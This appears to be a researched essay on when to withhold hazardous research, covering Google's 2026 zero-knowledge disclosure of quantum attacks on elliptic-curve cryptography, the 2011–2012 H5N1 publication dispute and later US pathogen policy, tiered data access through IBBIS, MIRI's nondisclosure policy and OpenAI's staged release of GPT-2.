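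Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reported two circuits for attacking the curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. Among earlier designs, the one with the fewest gates needed about 200 million, and more than twice as many qubits.

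The team estimated that either circuit could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly a twentieth of the previous figure. If the computer did half the work in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it was recorded.

Craig Gidney, a co-author, had found the improvement around mid-2025. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that he planned to publish it, as he had with similar work, but this time people objected. They argued that quantum computers might arrive within years and that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time, so the details could help attackers more than defenders.

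Babbush and colleagues likened their decision to coordinated disclosure, which allows longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in hardware. No vendor can simply update a blockchain, the shared record behind a cryptocurrency, because its users have to agree on changes. More than 1.7 million bitcoin are locked in an old format that exposes the public key, and many of the owners may have lost the private keys needed to move them. Some of that money may therefore be impossible to protect, so an embargo that lasted until everything was fixed might never end.

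The authors also had reason not to stay silent, because people who think an attack needs a far bigger computer than it does may put off preparing for it. But a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported warning can also do harm. They therefore published the estimates, withheld the circuits, and offered a mathematical proof that the circuits existed.

In Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) write that they "engaged with the U.S. government" to share the research responsibly. They do not say what the government wanted or whether it affected the decision. They urge other research teams to use the same disclosure method, and give no date for releasing the circuits.

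### What the proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Google's proof covers the most expensive step of the attack, adding two points on the curve. It works roughly like this:

1. Google wrote and published a checking program that takes a circuit as its input. Circuits of this kind are easy for an ordinary computer to simulate.
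2. The program computes a hash of the circuit for Google to publish, as Anthropic does for the flaws in its ledger.
3. The program uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs. Google could not simply choose easy ones, because any change to the circuit changes the tests.
4. The program runs the circuit on every test. It fails if an answer is wrong or if the circuit exceeds the stated limits on qubits and gates.
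5. Google ran all this in private, using software that turns a record of the run into a short proof. Anyone can check the proof and learn that the program finished successfully on a circuit with that hash.

A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs would have about a one in 2¹³⁰ chance (0.99⁹⁰²⁴) of passing all 9,024 tests. If the checking program works properly, readers can therefore be practically certain that the circuit is right for at least 99 per cent of inputs, which is good enough for the attack.

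The smaller circuit uses at most 2.7 million gates for one addition. The whole attack needs 28 additions, each with about 0.2 million gates of known overhead. That comes to about 81 million gates, within the announced limit of 90 million.

The proof hides the circuit, but the announcement still revealed which step had become more efficient and by how much. It also confirmed that the team had used two standard techniques, which the authors thought would surprise no one.

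*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography auditing firm Symbolic Software, lists what the proof leaves out. Readers still have to trust the calculation that leads from one addition to the whole attack, as well as the assumptions about hardware nobody has built. They also cannot look for ways to make the circuit more efficient. The firm nevertheless began advising clients to use post-quantum cryptography in all new systems, because moving too late could permanently expose their secrets, whereas moving too early would require some extra engineering.

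### The forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that it had a better circuit, though no such circuit existed. Google's original verification code accepted the proof, which reported no Toffoli gates and 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than Google's smaller circuit. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the forgery exploited bugs in Google's code. One bug let the firm hide resource-intensive operations from the counter, and another let its circuit perform operations that no quantum computer can.

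Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues submitted a revised paper on 15 April. The circuits were real and the estimates did not change. But for those two weeks, a team without a good circuit could have used the bugs to produce a proof that passed verification. Readers who believed the result were relying on Google's reputation, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

The zero-knowledge mathematics worked correctly, but the ordinary program built on top of it contained mistakes. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had released the program with good documentation. If a team published a proof but kept its checking program private, its mistakes would be much harder to find.

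### Rediscovery in two months

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that need about the same resources as Google's, with a full description and working code (*Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, 2026). He wrote that he was following the usual practice of making such results reproducible.

Google's earlier papers helped Schrottenloher. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a space-saving technique for a different quantum algorithm that relies on the same computationally demanding arithmetic. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could combine the two papers and did not expect the secret to last the year. He congratulated Schrottenloher in a post.

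Others soon improved on both sets of circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the computing resources needed for the same step, scored as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates. By 26 July the best score was less than half that of Google's low-gate circuit, although the contest problem was slightly easier than the one a real attack would have to solve. The last row of the table gives a version adapted to the harder problem. The teams' counting methods differ a little, and Google's figures are upper limits.

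| Circuit for one point addition | Made public in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | Withheld | 1,175 | 2.7 |
| Google, fewest gates | Withheld | 1,425 | 2.1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version | September | 1,162 | 1.7 |

*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), also from September, reports a circuit that requires about 45 per cent less work than the limit for Google's low-gate design.

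Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the contest paper and Google's. Realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes his response to the March announcement, in which he told people to "assume state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored" from then on. He added that a blackout in academic publications would be a telltale sign, much as Flerov had concluded in 1942. Within six months he had co-authored a better circuit, which was published in full.

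### Gidney's case for open publication

Gidney enjoyed publishing the proofs, but in June he concluded, "We should just publish openly." Most of his reasons apply only when the team holding the secret has announced that it exists.

The exception is that the team's earlier work revealed the secret. Quantum circuits for different purposes share many parts, so a team that hides one improvement may have to hide others too. This applies to any withheld result, announced or not. Google could perhaps have delayed the earlier paper as well, but that would have held back research unrelated to codebreaking.

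Gidney's other reasons are about what an announcement does:

- **It attracts people.** Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He mentions a contest that people were setting up as a direct result of Google's paper.
- **It tells them that a solution exists.** Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Google's readers also knew which step to work on and what figures to aim for.
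- **It identifies who has the secret.** A government or criminal group could then try to force it out of them. Gidney thinks this would make such a proof "idiotic" in a world where capable quantum computers already existed. It mattered much less in 2026.

The dates give some support to the first two. Gidney had his improvement for roughly nine months before the announcement, and nobody else published a similar one in that time, even though the revealing paper was in print for about four of those months. Someone else published one two months after the announcement.

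This is only one case, and Schrottenloher might have found the circuits anyway. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that Schrottenloher had already co-written the attack that used the fewest qubits. Staying silent doesn't guarantee that a secret will last either, as the independent discoveries of Spectre and Meltdown show. Still, the announcement probably made the rediscovery happen sooner. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* recalled a similar case from 2017, when researchers announced an attack on a conventional system without the details and someone else reconstructed it within a week.

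If Google had kept the whole result to itself, it would have avoided the problems of an announcement, but it could not have warned anybody. Defenders learned from the estimates that they needed to hurry, but other researchers also learned what was possible. A better zero-knowledge proof would not prevent this, because the proof never leaked the circuit. Publishing the same numbers without a proof would have helped rivals nearly as much, provided they believed Google.

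The stronger argument for open publication is that a two-month delay made almost no difference to how ready anyone was for a quantum attack. Two months can be long enough to repair an ordinary software flaw, but Google's own target for moving to post-quantum cryptography is 2029. Nobody can use these circuits without a quantum computer that does not exist yet, so withholding them helps only if they stay secret until one is built.

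Secrecy also kept defenders from seeing how much easier the attack could become. By September, anyone still planning around Google's March figures was overestimating the resources it would take. The open work that showed this will also help a future thief, but cryptocurrency developers can act on the new figures now, while the thief has to wait for the hardware.

Publishing a proof without details may still make sense when a method is hard enough to find, but Google's circuits were never likely to be that hard to find. A proof could also serve as a credible warning at the start of an embargo. Trail of Bits argues that a proof can show how urgent a repair is but cannot replace the benefits of eventually publishing the details. Google withheld its circuits with no planned end, so its approach offered less than the coordinated disclosure it was modelled on.

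In an earlier post, *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson compared estimates like Google's with the calculation that Frisch and Peierls kept out of print in 1940, and predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing such estimates. When Google's result reminded him of this comparison, the security experts he most respected told him that their field had decades of experience and that "the answer is that you publish".

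The comparison leaves out an important difference. In 1940, publishing how little uranium a bomb needed would have given ordinary people no way to protect themselves. People who use elliptic-curve cryptography can replace it, and an accurate estimate of the resources an attack needs gives them a reason to start.

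## The H5N1 bird flu papers, 2011 to 2012, and the rules that followed

In the autumn of 2011 the US government had to consider whether two papers about H5N1 bird flu would help health officials more than they would help someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Users can replace a weak cipher, but health officials can do little about a dangerous flu virus except watch for it and stockpile vaccines and drugs. The government's biosecurity advisers first recommended publishing the papers without the sensitive details. About three months later, the advisers recommended publishing revised versions of both. They judged that the new versions would not make misuse easy in the near term and could help officials monitor the virus. By then the government had also given up on redaction, because it had no workable way to share the details with only the people who needed them.

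### What the two studies showed

H5N1 mainly infects birds, but people sometimes catch it from them. In November 2011 Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam said that about 600 people had been infected so far and that 60 per cent of them had died. That rate is based only on confirmed cases, so it is too high if many mild infections went undiagnosed. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could.

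Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin both found that altered forms of H5N1 could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. A virus that spreads between ferrets won't necessarily spread between people. But NSABB explained that nobody had been sure until then whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and that the findings meant it could cause a future pandemic.

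Health officials could act on that finding without knowing how the researchers had altered the virus, but anyone who wanted to make the virus would need those details, so these papers looked like good candidates for redaction.

The finding was already public when the government asked the board for advice in October 2011. Fouchier had described it at a conference in Malta on 12 September, and three science journalists had reported it, according to *Science versus Spin* (Sandman, 2012).

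### The call for redaction and the pause

In December 2011 the board recommended that *Science* publish Fouchier's findings, and *Nature* Kawaoka's, without the details that could enable misuse. Vetted experts would get the full data and methods. The board was worried about accidents as well as terrorism. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it feared that publishing the details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses and so make an accidental release more likely.

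The advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back (CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012)). Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, points out that US law left the editors free to publish and the authors free to post the papers online. This was self-censorship under heavy pressure, because an author who posted his paper after the government had persuaded a major journal to withdraw its acceptance would have been risking his career.

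On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of H5N1 work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss the risks. The pause, which lasted a year, applied to experiments and did not settle what the journals should print.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought the authors and other experts together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The participants favoured full publication, and the researchers agreed to extend the pause while governments reviewed how secure the laboratories needed to be. The authors then revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

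### The votes of March 2012

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had clarified some scientific points.

The board's members agreed that research should be published without restriction unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the possible harm was so great that no benefit could justify it. They disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper fell under either exception.

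| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | Probably not. The altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The viruses spread through the air and seemed as dangerous as the natural strain. |
| Would it help health officials? | It might improve the monitoring of flu in animals and people, and decisions about vaccines. | Not soon. Natural viruses might evolve differently, and existing monitoring could not catch a fast-spreading virus in time. |
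| Could it mislead them? | More research was needed to confirm the benefits. | Yes. It might distract them from changes that matter more in nature. |
| What about other countries? | Withholding useful health information could damage the cooperation that everyone depends on in a pandemic. | Cooperation is essential, but the paper's benefits would still be slow to arrive. |

An earlier dispute supported the majority's argument about cooperation. Flu experts depend on countries where the virus is common to send them samples, and Indonesia had stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007 because it thought it got too little in return. If the United States had withheld the results of flu research from those countries, others might have stopped sharing samples too.

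The minority seems to have been closer to the truth about the benefits to surveillance. A *Nature* analysis from the time suggested that monitoring programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data. Kawaoka, however, thought the board had changed its mind because the authors had better explained how their results applied to viruses already circulating in birds.

The most important disagreement was a factual one about how dangerous Fouchier's virus was, although both sides had read the same manuscript and heard the same presentations. Even the majority did not think everything about H5N1 should be public. It advised Fouchier not to add information that would let someone make a virus both highly dangerous and airborne, and said such information would need separate consideration.

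No misuse of either paper has come to light since. This supports the majority's view only slightly, because attacks with engineered viruses would be very rare whatever the journals had printed.

### How Fouchier's account changed

Most people outside the board had first heard the virus described as terrifying. In November 2011 Fouchier told a reporter from *Science* that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". News outlets reported that it spread as easily as seasonal flu and killed the ferrets that caught it. Sandman found no sign that Fouchier or his institution disputed either claim for months afterward.

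At a public panel in the United States on 29 February 2012, Fouchier began to describe the virus in much less alarming terms. After the March vote, the editor of *Science* promised that the revised paper would state clearly that the virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air.

Sandman thinks Fouchier first wanted to attract interest and later to calm people down, though he admits he is inferring the motives. The board had the manuscripts and could question the authors, so it did not have to rely on interviews. But the people who knew most about how dangerous the result was also most wanted to publish it, as in nearly every case of this kind.

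Like Fouchier, other experts described the evidence in ways that suited their positions. Sandman noticed that experts who favoured publication tended to doubt that results in ferrets would hold for people, and to believe that many mild human cases had gone undiagnosed. Experts who opposed publication tended to take the opposite view on both questions. The two questions are unrelated, so many more experts should have had mixed views if they had simply been weighing the evidence.

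### Why redaction dropped out

By the time the board met in March, officials had judged the December plan for redaction too difficult to carry out. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that the members therefore had to vote for full publication or none. Some of the twelve who voted for publication may have preferred redaction to either option, so the vote is not good evidence that they thought redaction was wrong in principle.

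The plan needed someone to decide who had a legitimate need for the details, vet them, send them the material securely and stop them passing it on. Many of these people would be in countries where H5N1 was common in poultry, and laboratories that found a worrying virus there would want to discuss it with colleagues. Both the majority and the minority asked the government to build such a system anyway, for the next case.

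It was also late to start keeping the research secret. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, had argued that nobody should have funded it. But "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified," he said. He thought the board's reversal was practical, because much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak.

Withholding the details might not have delayed others for long either. Two groups had made the same basic discovery at about the same time and found some of the same changes in the virus. Fouchier said this overlap "was a shock to me and to Yoshi". The board expected that these and other laboratories would soon want to do similar experiments. A skilled group that knew the work was possible could probably have repeated it within a few years, but the worry about terrorists mostly concerned less skilled people, for whom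 the missing details would have mattered more.

### The charge of bias

Michael Osterholm, one of the board's members, complained about the meeting in a letter of 12 April to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy. Someone leaked the letter to *Nature*. Osterholm wrote that the agenda and the speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", and that most of the experts did this kind of flu research and had a stake in the result. He said he had suggested disinterested scientists with the right expertise, but the organisers had not invited them.

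He also complained that nobody who worked in frontline surveillance was at the meeting to confirm the speakers' claim that the papers would help surveillance. He called the classified security briefing, which he thought had influenced many members, incomplete and "useless". He thought that dropping redaction had only postponed the problem, because he had heard at the meeting that Fouchier already had another result that would raise the same questions.

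NIH did not reply before *Nature* published its story. The closest thing to an official answer came on 20 April, when NIH's director, Francis Collins, accepted the board's advice. In *NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts*, Collins (2012) did not mention the letter, but said that the board had considered the clarified papers, the views of experts in influenza biology, unpublished data on how the disease was spreading, and security information. According to its own report, the board also heard from public health officials, journal editors and security experts, some of them from other countries.

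This shows that the board heard from several kinds of expert, but it doesn't answer Osterholm's main point, that the flu experts had an interest in the outcome. Osterholm had been on the losing side of the vote, so he had a reason to criticise the meeting. But he also said he supported this kind of research, and he had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years. His charge seems plausible, at least in its milder form. If organisers invite the people who know most about a field, they will mostly get people who work in it, and that can bias the result even if nobody rigs the meeting.

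### An export licence for a scientific paper

In March 2012 officials in Fouchier's own country, the Netherlands, were also investigating whether they could use export controls to block his paper (CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012)). European rules restrict the export of technology that could help make biological weapons, and the officials held that sending the manuscript to a US journal counted as an export.

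Fouchier thought the rules' exemption for basic scientific research covered his paper, but he applied for a licence under protest. The government granted it in late April. *Science* published the paper on 21 June, weeks after Kawaoka's appeared in *Nature*.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Ron Fouchier had never needed an export licence to submit his paper. A Dutch district court sided with the government in September 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a licence was required, so Dutch virologists still could not be sure whether they needed one to submit similar papers.

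The licence was a legal requirement, so this part of the episode was not self-censorship. Licensing is also one of the obstacles to controlled access. If sending a manuscript to one journal requires a licence, sending the withheld details to vetted experts in a dozen countries might require many.

### Reviewing the work before anyone does it

The board thought the argument had come too late. In its report on the March meeting, NSABB wrote that people should identify and manage such problems early in the research, rather than wait until the work was finished or, worse, written up. Gregory Breit's committee had also worked from finished manuscripts in 1940, but their authors had not already announced the results at a conference.

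The difference between the two H5N1 papers supports the board's view. The minority voted against Fouchier's paper but accepted Kawaoka's, because Kawaoka had worked with a milder virus and his results were therefore less useful to someone planning an attack. By the manuscript stage, it was too late to choose a different virus. A reviewer who had seen both proposals before the work started could have asked Fouchier to consider a milder virus too, which might have prevented the dispute.

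A serious weakness of early review is that nobody knows the result yet. Before these studies, experts disagreed about whether H5N1 could spread between mammals at all. A committee that judged the proposals by their most likely outcome might have approved them with little scrutiny. Judging them by the worst outcome would have meant treating a great deal of harmless virology as dangerous too. The board seems to have seen this problem, because it wanted review to continue throughout a project and warned against unduly slowing research.

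### From reviewing research to banning it

The US government released its first general policy on such reviews on 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting. Federal agencies now had to review any research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. An agency that found a risk could ask for changes to the experiments, tighter security or limits on who would learn the results. If these measures were not enough, it could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw its funding.

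NIH had already checked its own projects and found fewer than ten that needed further attention. Ebright called the policy "a tremendous step forward", but he saw a big weakness in it because agencies would report their review results to their parent departments and nobody independent would check them.

Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued two more documents in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their pause. One of them set conditions for funding further H5N1 work of this kind. In September 2014, a new policy made universities, too, responsible for spotting risky projects.

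A month later, after several safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. People called this gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new abilities. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for a panel of experts to review such proposals before they were funded.

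After Covid-19 reopened the argument, the same advisory board proposed reforms in January 2023. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) noted that the pandemic had strengthened the case for oversight of a wider set of viruses. SARS-CoV-2 kills only a tiny fraction of the people it infects, so rules that covered only the deadliest pathogens would miss viruses like it.

The policy that followed in May 2024 combined the older ones and covered more experiments, although it was narrower than an earlier proposal (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government for being too lax, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work. Without that information, outsiders still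 could not check the reviews, which Ebright had complained about twelve years earlier.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy (University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*). NIH told the researchers it funded to check their projects for such work by the end of June. The new policy was due in early September 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026.

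*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It drops the list of pathogens and defines restricted research by its possible outcomes. Agencies may not fund work that is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily and changing which animals it can infect. Fouchier's study would almost certainly fall under the ban.

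Research that only might lead to one of those outcomes can still be funded after a review. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal qualifies, and a committee at their institution helps them assess the risks. A single national body then recommends whether to go ahead, normally within 90 days. If the work later turns out to be banned, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they break the rules, they or their institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

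This takes the board's advice about early review much further than the board did. The policy also tries to deal with uncertainty about results by counting an experiment as potentially dangerous only if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and not if that outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely. Reasonable experts will disagree about which likelihoods are non-trivial, and before 2011 they would have disagreed about H5N1.

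Journals keep most of their freedom. The policy suggests that they consider setting up special reviews, and that editors consider scrutinizing risky manuscripts more closely than usual. The bigger change is that, before the work starts, a funding agency can now make limits on sharing information a condition of the grant. The researchers' plan may also include warning a journal before they submit. The harms the policy lists can include "an information hazard", so officials may object to an experiment because of what readers would learn from it. A scientist in Fouchier's position would have to argue about publication before receiving the grant.

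Outsiders will learn somewhat more than they did under the old rules. The national review body has to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report on its recommendations every year, though it can leave sensitive information out of its reports. The agencies that set it up also award the grants it reviews, and some of its members are officials, so it may be independent of the researchers but not very independent of the government.

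Reactions were mixed. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer laboratories and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who favours strict controls, thought the wording so vague that officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

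How strict the policy is will therefore depend on each agency's guidance. The policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) and 180 days (16 January 2027). NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), used the earlier deadline and said that projects already flagged would stay paused until NIH's own requirements were ready. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still advised researchers to watch for those requirements. By then, some of the flagged projects had been paused for about a year and a half.

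The ban does not cover privately funded research, though officials are to look into that. It also excludes purely computational research, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Researchers who get sensitive results from such work still need somewhere to put them.

### Controlled access at last, in 2025

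In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and their partners tried the kind of mechanism that the board had asked for in 2012. They had studied the software that companies use to check orders for custom-made DNA and keep people from buying the genes for dangerous toxins or pathogens. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had begun to worry in 2023 that AI tools for designing proteins might help people evade those checks. The team worked with four DNA companies to test and improve the software (Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*).

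*Science*, which had waited months to print Fouchier's paper, published the study. Part of the data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that helps DNA companies prevent misuse. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. The lowest tier holds low-risk summaries, and the higher tiers hold sensitive technical data and the most sensitive software.

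People who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material and promise confidentiality. The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

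The IBBIS arrangement settles several questions left open in March 2012, including who decides, what applicants have to promise and how the secrecy can end. This was possible partly because IBBIS is a private body that holds the material with the authors' consent. A US agency would have caused a diplomatic problem every time it gave some foreign laboratories access and refused others.

The Microsoft team also had an easier case. The people who most needed its data were a fairly small number of companies and software developers, and several of them had helped with the study. By the time the paper came out they had improved the software, much as a vendor fixes a flaw before the finder publishes. H5N1 had no such fix, and the people who might have used Fouchier's details worked in health ministries and laboratories worldwide. The scheme is good evidence that controlled access can work for a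 small professional community, but much weaker evidence that it would have worked for flu.

IBBIS is not entirely disinterested either. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists an IBBIS staff member, Tessa Alexanian, as a contributor. IBBIS also has its own screening program, the Common Mechanism, so a developer of a competing program might have to ask IBBIS for data. Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding gene synthesis* notes that the Common Mechanism is free and open-source, so IBBIS has little commercial reason to refuse, but it would still be sensible to let applicants appeal to someone outside IBBIS.

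*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes extending tiered access to AI systems that could help people design dangerous organisms. Riskier tools would be harder to get. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a related proposal in *Science* for governing biological data.

Demand for the IBBIS material may also grow. From 13 July 2027, researchers funded by NIH must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy, under rules NIH issued in November 2026. Most suppliers can use the improved software without seeing the sensitive data, just as banks could use DES without knowing about differential cryptanalysis. But the people who write the next generation of screening software will need to see the data, and the committee will have to decide which of them to trust with it.

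## AI and alignment groups that withheld research, 2018 to 2026

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, decided to keep most of its future alignment research private. It decided this before it knew what the results would be, whereas the physicists, cryptographers and virologists who withheld results knew what they had found. MIRI knew the history, having published Katja Grace's study of Szilard a few years earlier.

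### MIRI closes its research

MIRI thought that people were still too confused about alignment to state the problem precisely. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for machine learning. Its staff hoped these would be easier to understand and direct than gradient descent, which companies use to train neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

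Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the safety worry about publishing with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with lower and upper limits to show how far rounding could have thrown off the answer. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered systems that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this by itself. Soares wanted everyone to have MIRI's theory if it turned out like interval arithmetic, but if it turned out like probability theory, publishing it might speed up AI by a route nobody would notice for five or ten years. He couldn't tell which to expect, so he favoured delaying publication, perhaps for a very long time.

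The other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would get out. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from MIRI's half-finished ideas. A group that saw no hazard in its work could want privacy for the same reasons, as start-ups often do. This makes the policy hard to judge as a safety measure, because MIRI expected to gain from it even if its worries about capabilities proved unfounded.

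Soares also listed the drawbacks he expected. Recruiting would be harder, visitors and remote researchers would have less to comment on, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved support. The longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they would be to find it themselves. He still expected the research to go significantly faster on balance.

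Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the policy was useful "if only so that it generates data for the community" about what happens when a group adopts one.

### What came of it

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) reported that the research push had "largely failed". Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. Soares was unsure whether it failed because they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause.

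There is not enough evidence to conclude that secrecy caused MIRI's project to fail, though it is an obvious possible cause because MIRI had expected it to speed up the research. Nobody ran an open version of the same project for comparison, and attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail whether or not researchers publish their work. An outside critic might have found a fatal flaw in the first year. But there may have been no flaw that an outsider could see, or secrecy may have helped MIRI get further than it otherwise would have.

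The harm to everyone else is easier to see. MIRI announced that a mostly secret project had failed but revealed very little about why. It didn't explain the technical approach, so a researcher who wanted to try something similar couldn't learn what MIRI had tried or where it got stuck. Clark's data had the same limitation.

Money was less of a problem than Soares had feared. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and spent a little over $7.4 million. It skipped its formal winter fundraiser, partly because support had been strong.

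MIRI also made exceptions to the policy. In 2020 it published two mathematical frameworks for reasoning about agents, while warning that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. At least one researcher joined on the understanding that his work would stay public by default. MIRI's staff described the policy as a way to spare people from deciding too early whether to publish, and saw no need for bureaucracy when everyone on a project thought the work was obviously safe to publish.

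Some people outside MIRI worried that secrecy could also keep researchers from discussing things that weren't secret. A researcher who agrees to keep even one badly chosen secret has to check every remark to outsiders and may be unable to give the real reasons for a belief. Many will find it easier to stop talking, and MIRI's accounts would not show that loss to public discussion.

In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, aiming to get governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It did so for two reasons unrelated to how well secrecy had worked: it had even less hope of a technical solution in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

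### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI had already predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It first prominently withheld research for such reasons less than three months after MIRI's announcement.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word in text from about eight million web pages, and could continue a short opening for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because people might use them to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a model borrowed from software security. The following year, Shevlane and Dafoe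 questioned how well that model fits AI.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version the public could download |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

OpenAI held back the larger versions while it waited for information. It had no fix coming, whereas a software embargo gives the vendor time to write one. It watched for misuse of the smaller versions and gave larger ones to a few universities to study how people might misuse them and whether a program could detect the text the models generated. OpenAI admitted from the start that other groups could build the same thing, and hoped mainly to give the field time to talk.

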